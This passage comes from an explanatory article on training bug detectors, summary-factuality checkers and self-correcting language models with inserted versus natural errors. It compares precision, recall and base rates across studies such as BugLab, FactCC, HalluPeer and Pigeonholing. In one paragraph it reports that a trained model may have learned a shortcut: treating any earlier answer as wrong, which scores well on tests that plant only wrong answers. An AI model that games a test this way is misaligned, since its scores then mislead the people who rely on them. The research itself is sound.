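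Unfamiliar errors mainly lower recall. A lower base rate reduces precision, even if the detector is exactly as good as before. If *b* is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers that the detector flags), then

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

The term *bR* is the share of all answers that are wrong and flagged, and (1 − *b*)*F* is the share that are correct but flagged. The table applies the formula to a detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers.

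| Base rate | Wrong answers flagged, per 10,000 reviewed | Correct answers flagged, per 10,000 reviewed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 1 in 5 | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 1 in 20 | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4 | about 1,000 | 0.4% |

To reach even 50% precision at the lowest base rate, this detector would have to flag at most about one in 2,500 correct answers. A test set in which half the answers are wrong can't show whether it meets that limit.

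### Choosing bugs that are hard to find

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) describes BugLab, a Microsoft Research system that trains a model to choose bugs that are harder to find than random ones. This model, the *selector*, picks a small edit to a Python function from those that fixed rules allow, and a second model, the *detector*, tries to find the edit and undo it. The edits replace one variable with another, swap two arguments in a function call, or change an operator such as `<` or a simple value such as 0 or True. The selector learns to pick the edits that the detector handles worst, much as the inserter in SPC later learned to insert errors that its critic missed.

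Allamanis and colleagues tested the detector on functions with randomly inserted bugs and on 2,374 natural bugs that developers had fixed in published Python packages. The best version gave the right location and repair for 70.3% of the examples in the random set, but only 26.4% of the natural bugs. Most of the drop came from failures to locate the bug. When given the location, the detector chose the right repair for 72.0% of the natural bugs and 84.5% of the random ones.

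| Type of bug | Random bugs located | Natural bugs located |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 84.9% | 35.3% |
| Swapped arguments | 85.0% | 33.2% |
| Wrong comparison operator | 83.9% | 33.7% |
| Wrong arithmetic operator | 83.0% | 27.2% |
| Wrong Boolean operator | 71.8% | 27.6% |
| Wrong simple value | 71.7% | 21.6% |
| Wrong assignment operator | 96.1% | 20.0% |

Every bug type became much harder to locate, so a different mix of types cannot explain the gap. Inserting bug types in the same proportions as natural ones would still not reproduce whatever makes a natural wrong variable harder to spot than a random one.

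The lower accuracy on natural bugs may be partly due to how those bugs were selected. Allamanis and colleagues suspect that developers fix most such bugs while testing code on their own machines, so only those that escape notice enter a project's history. The CriticGPT tests selected natural bugs in almost the opposite way, using only those a rater had already spotted. A fall in accuracy from inserted to natural errors therefore reflects both the detector's unfamiliarity with natural errors and their difficulty, which depends on how they were collected.

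Compared with random selection, using a learned selector to choose hard bugs raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on random bugs and by 3.0 points on natural ones. The selected bugs were no more typical, and Allamanis and colleagues describe them as "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic". Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of the selected bugs but 11.9% of the natural ones, while wrong comparison operators made up 7.4% of the selected bugs and 17.1% of the natural ones.

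False alarms remained the larger problem. When Allamanis and colleagues ran the detectors on code in which the natural bugs had been fixed, the detector trained with the learned selector reported a bug in about 67% of cases, compared with about 53% for the one trained with random selection. Both had been trained mostly on faulty code, because the program made five altered copies of each function and kept one unaltered. The learned selector raised a combined measure of precision and recall across all thresholds from 0.108 to 0.160, so the detector had become better at ranking suspicious code as well as more likely to report a bug.

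The researchers then ran their best detector on about 4,000 popular packages and inspected 1,000 of its warnings, of which only 19 were real bugs. Most of the false alarms were about simple values, such as the number of times a program retries a network request, where a different number would be a different setting and not a mistake. Others arose because the selector had treated some edits that didn't change the code's behavior as bugs, and the detector learned to report them. For example, Python's `find` function returns −1 if it finds no match and never returns anything lower, so testing for "−1 or less" is the same as testing for "exactly −1". BugLab had no check like SPC's to discard harmless edits.

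### Three test sets for the same detector

Of 1,000 BugLab warnings, 19 were correct. The low rate could be because the bugs were unlike those in its training data, because bugs are rare in real code, or both. He et al. separated these causes by changing one at a time.

They studied three types of bug. In *variable misuse*, the programmer uses the wrong variable. For example, a function in the image library imgaug was supposed to check a horizontal and a vertical shift, but one of its checks on `y_px` used `x_px` instead. A *wrong binary operator* is a mistake such as `<` for `<=`, as in the interval function. An *argument swap* passes a function's arguments in the wrong order, as in `isinstance(int, x)` for `isinstance(x, int)`.

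For variable misuse, the researchers started from CuBERT, a 340-million-parameter model already trained on source code. They trained it further on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with one randomly inserted bug, then tested it on three sets.

| Test set | Functions with a bug | Correct functions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs | 336 | 336 | Close to perfect |
| Natural bugs | 336 | 336 | Precision 7 points lower, recall 56 points lower |
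| Natural bugs among much correct code | 336 | 61,539 | Precision of 3% |

Replacing the inserted bugs with natural ones changes only the errors. The detector missed most of the natural bugs, but its precision hardly fell because the balanced set has few correct functions that could trigger a false alarm. Adding correct code then changes only the base rate of bugs. The detector found the same bugs as before, but thousands of false warnings far outnumbered the correct ones.

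When bugs are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make precision very low, as happened with a similar detector that was also trained only on inserted bugs. On the largest set, it caught 119 of the 336 bugs with a precision of 3.4%, which implies about 3,350 false alarms, or 5.4% of the correct functions. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be about 87% on a set with equal numbers of buggy and correct functions.

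Even in the largest test set, where one function in 184 has a known bug, bugs are more common than in the estimate that He and colleagues cite. A function also counts as correct if the project's history contains no fix for it, so some of the false alarms may have been bugs that nobody had noticed.

### Two-phase training

To address this, He et al. trained the detector in two phases. The detector first trains on a large balanced set, which for variable misuse had 147,409 functions with an inserted bug and the same number of correct ones. It then trains on a small number of natural bugs among a realistic amount of correct code, in this case 626 bugs and 118,888 correct functions. The researchers took the natural bugs from fixes in the histories of open-source projects, and used different projects for training and testing so that the detector could not benefit from having seen the same code.

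The method also changes how the detector learns. A separate part of the network decides whether the function has a bug at all, before or after other parts locate and repair it. The loss in both phases gives little weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently:

loss = −(1 − *p*)² log *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At *p* = 0.9, the factor (1 − *p*)² reduces the ordinary loss a hundredfold, while at *p* = 0.1 it reduces it by only about a fifth. The easy correct functions, which vastly outnumber the bugs in phase two, therefore don't dominate the training. These additions helped somewhat. Without any one of them, precision on variable misuse was between 49% and 64%, compared with 65% for the full method.

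The most relevant comparisons for inserted errors keep the model the same and change only the training data. Each cell gives precision, then recall, as percentages, for detecting natural bugs mixed in with a large amount of correct code.

| Training data | Variable misuse | Wrong operator | Argument swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs, balanced | 3.4 / 35.4 | 9.7 / 49.1 | 1.3 / 39.8 |
| Natural bugs at a realistic base rate | 0 / 0 | 47.7 / 25.9 | 0 / 0 |
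| Both of these sets mixed in one phase | 5.7 / 24.1 | 13.0 / 41.6 | 2.0 / 32.9 |
| Inserted bugs, then inserted bugs at a realistic base rate | 35.6 / 6.3 | 26.9 / 5.9 | 44.2 / 7.7 |
| Inserted bugs, then natural bugs at a realistic base rate | 64.8 / 13.7 | 52.3 / 44.0 | 73.7 / 5.7 |

When phase two uses inserted bugs, the detector learns from the base rate that bugs are rare, so it flags much less code. For variable misuse, false alarms fall from about 3,350 to 38, but the number of bugs caught also falls, from 119 to 21.

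Replacing the inserted bugs in phase two with natural ones, at the same base rate, isolates the effect of the errors themselves. The detector then catches 46 bugs with 25 false alarms, so it learned something from a few hundred natural bugs that it had not learned from about 150,000 inserted ones.

The inserted bugs were still necessary. When He and colleagues trained only on natural bugs, the detector classified every function as correct for two of the three bug types, apparently because the training set had too few bugs among so much correct code for it to learn to recognize them. Mixing the two sets in one phase did little better than using inserted bugs alone, which He and colleagues attribute to the inserted bugs outnumbering the natural ones. The mixed set also had a far higher proportion of buggy code than the test set, and this mismatch may again have caused the low precision.

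It is less clear how many natural bugs a developer needs. As He and colleagues added natural data to phase two, recall first fell and began to rise only when they used between 16% and 32% of the data, or roughly 100 to 200 bugs for variable misuse. A smaller collection might make a detector less likely to flag code without much improving its ability to recognize natural errors.

The results for argument swaps are weaker. Using natural instead of inserted bugs in phase two reduced false alarms from 24 to 5, but also reduced bugs caught from 19 to 14. Across all thresholds, the full method had no clear advantage over training on inserted bugs alone. For the other two bug types, it did three to four times as well on the same measure.

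He and colleagues also tested whether training on BugLab's harder bugs would make natural ones unnecessary. They took the kind of graph-based network that Allamanis and colleagues had used and trained it on bugs from the learned selector. Compared with training on random bugs, this raised recall for variable misuse from 36.3% to 50.6%, but precision stayed near 1%. For wrong operators, precision fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. Training on harder inserted bugs does not teach the detector how rare bugs are.

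Starting with the selected bugs sometimes gave better results after phase two. For wrong operators, the network trained first on selected bugs reached a recall of 32.2%, compared with 11.8% for the one trained first on random bugs, and its precision was slightly higher. For variable misuse, neither network caught more than four of the 336 bugs.

### Warnings on live projects

To see whether the gains held outside the test set, He and colleagues ran the finished detectors on the latest code of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Two of the researchers independently judged 100 randomly chosen warnings for each bug type, then settled their disagreements. They separated bugs from *quality issues*, such as unused variables, which do not make the program behave wrongly.

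| Detector | Bugs | Quality issues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong operator | 6 | 80 | 14 |
| Wrong operator, common style warnings removed | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Argument swap | 17 | 3 | 80 |

Half of the variable-misuse warnings were real bugs, compared with 19 in 1,000 of BugLab's warnings across all its bug types. The difference is too large to be explained by differences in judgement, though the inspectors were checking their own detector and could not count the bugs it missed.

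The operator detector's warnings were mostly nitpicks. Many flagged code that compares a value with `None` using `==`, where Python's conventions recommend `is`. The detector learned this from the natural data, because developers often correct such comparisons and He and colleagues had collected the corrections as bugs. Some of its high recall on the test set may therefore come from recognising this style issue. Natural errors taken from project histories include whatever developers chose to change, even trivial things.

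The argument-swap detector had a precision of 74% on the test set but only 17% on live projects, or 20% if quality issues count as correct warnings. The 74% figure is based on 19 warnings. Most of the false alarms involved project-specific functions, whose argument order the detector could not determine.

### Rule-corrupted summaries

Researchers working on text also had few labelled natural errors to start with. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) wanted to detect summary sentences that contradict the article. They studied the mistakes of summarization models, found that most involved names, numbers and pronouns, and then wrote rules to imitate these mistakes.

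*FactCC* is a detector built by training BERT, a small language model, to recognize errors that a program inserted into sentences from news articles. The program replaces a name or number with another from the same article, swaps a pronoun or adds a "not". In one example, it replaces the football coach Guy Luzon with "Bordeaux". It also makes harmless variants by translating sentences into another language and back, so that the detector doesn't treat every rewording as an error. It randomly repeats or deletes words in both groups so that clumsy wording doesn't reveal the label. The program produced about a million examples, half of them wrong.

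Kryściński and colleagues labelled 503 sentences from real summarization models and tested FactCC on them. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect sentences, was 74.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same model scored 51.5% when trained instead on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and 52.1% when trained on a fact-checking dataset. Training on errors inserted by rule therefore worked much better than training on large sets of examples that people had written for a related task.

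Most of FactCC's mistakes involved common-sense errors, which people notice easily but which are hard to express as a rule for altering a sentence. More training data from FactCC's existing rules would not have covered them.

A second version of FactCC also highlighted the suspicious words and the relevant part of the article. People checking sentences with these highlights worked 21% faster. Their agreement with each other rose from 0.16 to 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though higher agreement does not mean that their judgements were more accurate.

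Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, checked how far this success extended on two collections of news summaries. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article's wording, while each XSum summary condenses a BBC article into one sentence that often combines distant parts of it.

The researchers inserted errors in two ways. One used the rules from FactCC. The other had a language model paraphrase a correct summary and took its tenth-best attempt, assuming that low-ranked paraphrases often add something false. The paraphrasing errors come from a model's own writing, so they ought to resemble natural ones more closely. The researchers trained separate detectors on each collection, and others on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the natural errors. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across three detector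 designs.

| Training data | New inserted errors | Natural errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Natural errors, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors inserted by rule | 94–96% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | – | 56% at best | 66–79% |

Detectors trained on about 40,000 to 50,000 examples with inserted errors did little better than guessing on XSum, though they were almost perfect on new inserted errors of the same kind. The paraphrases were no better than the rules.

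Goyal and Durrett examined the natural errors by hand to find out why. In 60% of the errors from summarization models trained on XSum, the model had added information that was not in the article. Models trained on CNN/Daily Mail rarely did this. Their mistakes typically came from shortening or merging sentences, as when a summary put two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands" instead of in hospital after a trip there. A rule that swaps two names from the same article produces errors more like these than like the additions in XSum summaries.

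The human-labelled XSum training examples came from the same collection of labels as the test examples, so a detector trained on them could learn what those particular labellers counted as an error. This gave the human-labelled data an advantage beyond the errors it contained, but it does not explain why the detectors trained on inserted errors were near chance.

Detectors trained on natural errors did not transfer everywhere either. The best detector trained on XSum's natural errors scored 56% on CNN/Daily Mail, well below the detectors trained with FactCC's rules. Within XSum, a detector trained on some summarization models' mistakes found another model's mistakes almost equally well. This suggests that, for training a critic, collecting natural errors from the right task may matter more than collecting them from the right model, though all the models compared had trained on the same summaries.

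Training on the location of errors also helped. With the same 2,000 summaries, a detector that learned only whether each summary was wrong scored 65.6%, and one that also learned which words were wrong scored 78.7%. Inserted errors have known locations and need no extra labeling, but this did not help on XSum because the inserted errors were too different from real ones.

Goyal and Durrett then used the best detector to find unsupported words in the summaries that a model trains on, and left those words out of the training. McAleese and colleagues considered such a step too expensive for CriticGPT. People judged 46.5% of the new model's summaries factual, compared with 37.4% for a model trained in the usual way. The comparison covered only 50 articles, and the detector had learned from natural errors, but it shows that an imperfect error finder can improve a model when used to filter its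 training data.

### Repeating the comparison with language models

Base rates matter for a critic of any size. Language models write wrong code more often than one time in 2,000, so a critic of their answers probably works at a more favourable base rate than BugLab did. It can still produce mostly false alarms if the answers are usually right, and CriticGPT often made false claims even on code with known bugs. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes newer bug detectors based on language models as often having high false-positive rates, which leaves people with more reports than they can check. It uses a program to generate a test that triggers the reported bug, so that a person need not rely on the written explanation.

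The difference between inserted and natural errors may matter less for large models. A small detector has to learn what a bug looks like mostly from the inserted examples. A large language model has already been trained on a lot of faulty code and discussion of it, so training on inserted bugs may mainly teach it to report what it can already recognise. He and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After the same two training phases, CuBERT, which had earlier training on code, caught 13.7% of variable misuses, while the graph-based network, which had none, caught 1.2%. CuBERT's precision was also higher. The two models differ in design, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier training.

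Some of the performance gap between artificial and real errors also appears without training on inserted errors. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on security flaws in artificial example programs and in real projects. Models did well on the tidy artificial code but struggled with the variety of the real code. The older detectors may therefore have done poorly on natural bugs partly because real code is harder to judge.

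The most encouraging repeat of the older experiments is *HalluPeer* (2026), which tested the detection of errors in peer reviews of scientific papers. The researchers had a language model insert errors into reviews for one machine-learning conference and trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to detect them. They then collected 1,161 reviews from another conference and found 20 natural errors by hand. The detector, trained only on inserted errors, caught all 20. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 100%, but even the lower end is far above the recall of He and colleagues' detector on natural bugs.

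It also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without an error (about 252), so only about 7% of its warnings were correct. On a balanced test set, the same rates would give about 82% precision. The detector largely overcame the difference in errors, at least for these 20, but not the difference in base rate.

*HalluPeer* also tested whether the detector had learned one model's way of writing errors. The detector's score hardly changed when two other language models inserted the errors in the test reviews. All three models followed the same list of error types and the same procedure, so the test could not show whether the detector depended on that list.

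The table-reading critic that Yang and colleagues trained on inserted errors transferred less well than the *HalluPeer* detector. Its training errors came from fixed rules, whereas a language model wrote those in *HalluPeer*. The *HalluPeer* detector was also eight times as large. Either difference could explain why it transferred better.

Inserted errors can also supplement natural ones. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) added 2,500 vulnerable programs written by language models, 100 for each of 25 types of security flaw, to a training set of real vulnerabilities. The accuracy of UniXcoder, a small code model, rose from 76.7% to 87.4%. Some of the gain may come from better coverage of rare flaws, since every type got the same number of new examples. He and colleagues had gained little from mixing inserted and natural bugs in one training phase, but their inserted bugs outnumbered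 the natural ones by more than 200 to 1.

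## Why covering the natural errors may not be enough

The older detectors trained on edits that often did not resemble real bugs, so training might transfer if the inserted errors included the ones models really make. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using tasks simple enough to compare inserted and natural errors exactly. They studied self-correction, in which a model fixes mistakes in its own working, so the evidence about critics is indirect.

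The idea came from self-driving cars. A system trained only on correct driving drifted until it straddled the edge of its lane, because its training data had few examples of recovery. Its developers solved this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back. Wu and colleagues wanted to teach language models to recover in a similar way, without the expense of reinforcement learning.

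### Training on inserted mistakes

The researchers used three small models: Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters, and versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion each. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, both with written steps. For each task, they trained one version of each model on correct solutions only and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions had one to four errors inserted at random steps.

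To insert an error, the program replaces a correct step with three others, as in this example from the multiplication of 1234 by 5678:

1. The wrong step, "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252."
2. A recognition sentence, "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. The original step, "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252."

The training loss excludes the incorrect step, so the model does not learn to make the error. That step still remains in context while the model learns to predict the next two steps.

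Wu and colleagues designed the multiplication errors by inspecting the mistakes of two fine-tuned models, Qwen2.5 and a Gemma 2 model that they kept out of the main tests. In addition steps, half of the inserted errors add or omit a carry. The other half, and all the errors in other steps, change one or two digits or add a small random number to the result.

In the Sudoku solutions, every move fills a cell that has only one possible digit. Half of the inserted errors are invalid moves, such as repeating a digit in a row. The other half fill a cell that still has several possible digits, which counts as an error even if the digit turns out to be right. Inserting only invalid moves did not teach the models to correct themselves.

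### How well the inserter covered natural errors

For multiplication, the researchers tested whether the inserter could reproduce natural errors exactly. They collected 100 faulty solutions from each model trained only on correct ones. At the first wrong step in each solution, they ran the inserter 10,000 times and checked whether it ever produced the same wrong step. It did for 95.3% of Qwen's errors, 99.0% of Gemma's and 96.0% of Llama's.

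With so many attempts, even an unlikely error will probably appear. An error that the inserter produces on average three times in 10,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that many. But the model trains on only a few errors in any one solution.

Wu and colleagues therefore also estimated how likely the inserter was to produce each natural error. The probability was above 15% for about 70% of Qwen's errors and 30% of Gemma's. Carry errors help explain these high probabilities. The inserter can put a carry error only in a column that adds up to 9 or 10. In the addition above, only the leftmost column does, so the inserter produces 106252 half of the time.

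### The drop on natural errors

To test recognition, the researchers cut off a solution just after its first error and had the model continue. Some errors came from the inserter. The natural ones came from the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions, so they were a closely related model's mistakes, not strictly the tested model's own. The tested model had to write the recognition sentence immediately and then give a correct step.

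| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Correction transferred poorly to natural errors, even where recognition transferred best. Qwen corrected 99% of the inserted multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones, which means it fixed only about half of the natural errors it recognised. Wu and colleagues report that when models recognised an error but did not correct it, they almost always repeated the same wrong step. Making the output more random did not close the gap, and giving more weight to the recognition and correction steps in training made no significant difference.

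Training on inserted errors raised the share of correct final answers in multiplication by less than five percentage points. In Sudoku, it raised the share by roughly ten points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma. Qwen's small gain in multiplication is weak evidence of failure, because the version trained on correct solutions already got 92% right, so correcting 40% of the remaining errors would add only about three points.

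The coverage check also supports a narrower conclusion than the recognition results might suggest, because the researchers did not report coverage for Sudoku, which had the largest drop in the table. In multiplication, Qwen's errors were the ones that the inserter often produced with high probability, and Qwen's recognition fell much less than Gemma's. This suggests that how often natural errors appear in training matters, not only whether they can appear. But two models are too few to establish this, and Qwen was also a mathematics specialist.

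### Errors that do not surprise the model

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context. A model tends to make particular errors at particular steps, and they conclude that what it learned from inserted errors did not extend to those cases. They had first considered a simpler explanation, that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. To test this, they chose Sudoku, where checking a move is easier than finding one, and recognition fell there too.

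Another possible explanation is that the models learned to flag steps to which they assigned a low probability. This is an inference, not a finding of the study. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next step, and the negative logarithm of that probability measures the step's surprise. The figures below are invented to show how this explanation would work.

| Step | Probability the model gives it | Surprise |
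|---|---|---|
| Correct result of an easy addition | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Error inserted into that addition | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| Correct result of an addition the model gets wrong | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| The model's own error in that addition | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A model that flagged every step with a surprise above 2 would catch the inserted error but miss its own. Even the correct result of the second addition would have a higher surprise than the model's own error.

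An inserter can cover all of the model's errors even if most of the errors it inserts are implausible to the model. As a rough example, multiplying four-digit numbers takes about seven steps (four multiplications and three additions). If Qwen gets 92% of the answers right and any wrong step spoils the answer, it gets about 1.2% of its steps wrong. An error inserted at a random step has about a 1 in 85 chance of landing on a step that Qwen would get wrong. If the inserter has a 15% chance of producing Qwen's mistake at that step, only about one in 560 inserted errors is one that Qwen would have made there.

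Flagging surprising steps would therefore catch almost every inserted error in training, so training would do little to teach the model a better method. This could also explain why the models repeated their mistakes. When a model redoes a step, the cause of the original error remains, so the same result is still the most likely. By contrast, a car that has drifted out of its lane can steer back regardless of what caused the drift.

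The explanation does not fit all the results. Qwen still recognised 78% of the natural multiplication errors, so it must have learned to do more than react to surprise. Llama got only 2% of its multiplications right, which implies it made mistakes in a large share of its steps. Inserted errors would often have occurred in those steps, yet its recognition also dropped sharply.

A plausible alternative is that natural errors are harder to check. They occur where the model's arithmetic is weak, and a model that cannot do a step reliably may not be able to check it either. Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but suggest that a model may learn to compute a step and to check it separately, without learning to use the result of the check to change its answer.

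They also tried prompting language models to insert more realistic errors. In these early attempts, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made errors that looked unnatural. Such errors would be even easier to flag without checking the arithmetic.

### Whether critics share the problem

These results come from small models that learned by imitating corrections. A critic is usually much larger, may be trained with reinforcement learning, and reads a finished answer instead of continuing it. CriticGPT also had to explain each problem. Small classifiers struggled to detect its inserted bugs, which suggests those bugs were not obviously surprising.

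Models often fail to correct errors that appear to be their own, even when they can correct the same errors in someone else's text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then measured how often the model reached the right answer. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's reply.

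This effect cannot explain the drop that Wu and colleagues found, because they placed both inserted and natural errors in the model's own working. But it suggests that tests of self-correction may underestimate what the same model could do as a critic.

Tsui found that Llama-3.1-8B often corrected inserted errors in the user's message but rarely corrected errors it had made itself, even when those were also put in the user's message.

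| Errors shown to Llama-3.1-8B in the user's message | Right answer reached |
|---|---|
| Inserted into very easy questions | 79.7% |
| Inserted into school mathematics solutions | 65.2% |
| Its own, from ProcessBench | 9.9% |
| Its own factual errors, from RewardBench 2 | 10.8% |
| Its own mathematical errors, from RewardBench 2 | 4.3% |

The comparison mixes the source of an error with its difficulty, because the model had already failed every problem in the last three rows. Leaving out the two hardest parts of ProcessBench raised the model's success rate there only to 12.4%, but it had failed the remaining problems too. The test also requires more than a critic has to do, since a critic can point out a wrong step without solving the problem. Tsui treats the figures for natural errors as a lower bound on how many of them the models had the knowledge to catch.

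A critic that starts from the same checkpoint as the model it reviews, as CriticGPT did, could share that model's blind spots. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly learned during pretraining that a library function returns a sorted list. It may write code that relies on this, and a critic that learned the same thing would not flag the error. The critic may still easily catch a bug that a contractor inserts into a different part of the code, so the catch rate on inserted bugs would not reveal the shared mistake.

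The blind spots are only partial. CriticGPT caught the faulty `startswith()` check that ChatGPT had written, and it found more of the known natural bugs than a ChatGPT trained on a comparable budget. But that comparison covered only bugs that raters had already caught.

A critic from another model family might not make the same mistakes, though models trained on similar data could still share many of them. SPC's gains on natural errors do not show whether a critic can catch mistakes it would also make, because the solutions in ProcessBench came from a variety of models.

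Tsui also found that training can make a model more likely to correct errors in its own reply. He fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, almost none of them about mathematics. The gap between the model's success rates on errors in the user's message and errors in its own reply shrank by 76%. For inserted errors in school mathematics, its success rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% on errors in its own reply, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on errors in the user's message.

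This training used imitation, so imitation alone does not prevent a model from learning to correct errors in its reply. But the errors in these tests were inserted or came from other models' solutions, and the models in the multiplication and Sudoku study also corrected inserted errors well. It remains unsettled why writing an error makes a model less able to detect it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that earlier work had not formally explained this effect.

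### Reinforcement learning with wrong answers

Wu and colleagues say their results help explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, has been so effective at producing self-correction. They did not test this claim, since they trained none of their models that way. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with inserted errors and reports large improvements.

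Their term *pigeonholing* describes how an answer already in a conversation narrows what a model says next. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers picked a wrong option at random, presented it as either the user's suggestion or the model's own answer from earlier turns, and asked the question again. They did not tell the model that the answer was wrong.

They trained three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters with PPO, rewarding correct answers to questions that came with such errors. One training set covered science and the other covered reasoning about people's beliefs and intentions. The tests included datasets the models had not trained on. Compared with PPO on ordinary questions, this training raised accuracy by a relative 43% when the error appeared as the model's earlier answer and by a relative 60% when it came from the user.

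The table shows four results on datasets kept out of training. GPQA-D has difficult science questions, and MotiveBench asks about people's motives.

| Model and source of the wrong answer | Test | Untrained, no wrong answer | Ordinary PPO, wrong answer shown | PPO with inserted errors, wrong answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, user | GPQA-D | 28.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, three earlier turns | GPQA-D | 13.6% | 4.0% | 33.8% |
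| Qwen3-4B, three earlier turns | GPQA-D | 40.9% | 16.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, three earlier turns | MotiveBench | 67.4% | 42.5% | 62.1% |

In the first row, training almost completely removed the harm from the wrong answer. In the third it did very little.

Gemma may have learned to assume that earlier answers are wrong instead of learning to check them. After training, it scored 33.8% with a wrong answer in the conversation but only 14.1% on its first attempt without one. GPQA-D questions have four options, so a model that ruled out the option it had seen and guessed among the other three would score 33.3%. The tests with planted answers used only wrong ones, so this shortcut would improve scores on them. A critic that used the same shortcut would flag correct answers as wrong.

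The benefit may not depend on reinforcement learning either. Nam and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Training with inserted errors raised accuracy by about 34% to 35% compared with ordinary DPO. When the user made a wrong suggestion, Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.9% on MotiveBench after this training, compared with 0.5% after ordinary DPO.

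### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Wu and colleagues | Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Imitating written corrections | PPO or DPO |
| Errors in the main test | Natural | Inserted, as in training |
| Place of the error | In the solution being written | In an earlier turn or the user's message |
| What the model must do | Flag the wrong step and redo it | Answer the whole question again |
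| Model size | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 2 to 4 billion parameters |

The most important difference is probably the errors in the main test. Nam and colleagues changed the questions between training and testing but inserted errors the same way, so their results show transfer to new subjects, not to natural errors.

When Nam and colleagues tested the models on their own answers over several attempts, the improvements were small and mixed. After three attempts at GPQA-D, PPO with inserted errors led ordinary PPO by 1.0 percentage point for Qwen2.5-3B, 8.1 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.0 for Qwen3-4B. On SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, the leads were between 0 and 1.9 points. GPQA-D has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about three points, and even Gemma's lead could be due to chance. Nam and colleagues distinguish between a model's ability to ignore a misleading answer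 and its ability to solve a problem it could not solve before. Correcting natural errors often requires the second ability. On this evidence, the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

To separate the explanations, researchers could train four critics from the same starting model on the same task, one for each combination of training method (imitation or reinforcement learning) and error type (inserted or natural). They would then test every critic on both types of error, with the errors at the same place in the solution. If reinforcement learning is what matters, both critics trained with it should do well on natural errors. If the training errors matter more, the two critics trained on natural errors should do better, whatever the method.

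Researchers could use the same test to check the role of surprise. Before training, they would record the probability the starting model gives each wrong step, and whether it can do that step correctly when asked separately. They could then compare inserted and natural errors that are equally probable and equally difficult. If surprise explains the drop, recognition should be about the same for both kinds of error at a given probability, and should fall as the errors become more probable.

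To apply the experiment to critics, the researchers would have each version comment on finished solutions by its own starting model and by a model from another family. If a critic shared its starting model's blind spots, it would catch a smaller share of that model's errors than of the other model's, after allowing for difficulty. The researchers would also include correct solutions to measure false alarms.

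## Ways to bring training errors closer to natural ones

The multiplication study showed that an inserter that can reproduce almost every natural error may still rarely do so. Developers have therefore looked for training errors that come from real attempts to do a task. Much of this work trains agents that repair code, so it applies to critics only indirectly. A repair agent is told that the code is broken, through a bug report or a failing test, while a critic has to decide whether there is an error at all.

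### Bugs that appear while an agent adds a feature

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of getting bugs from a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and worked on 128 open-source projects. In *BugInstruct*, the agent had to insert a subtle bug that would make an existing test fail. In *FeatAdd*, it had to add a new feature of its own choosing without breaking anything, by making related changes in at least two files. The researchers then ran the project's tests and kept the result as a bug if any test failed. A language model wrote a bug report from the test output.

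Suppose the agent adds labels to the intervals in the merging function so that a calendar can show each meeting's name. It rewrites the loop with `<` instead of `<=` and changes two other files to pass the labels along. An existing test on touching intervals now fails. This is a natural error, although a contractor might have deliberately inserted the same bug.

Some of the FeatAdd bugs may be less accidental than this, because the agent sometimes knows it is supposed to break a test. Sonwane and colleagues' diagram of the process shows that if every test still passes, they ask the agent to keep changing the code until one fails.

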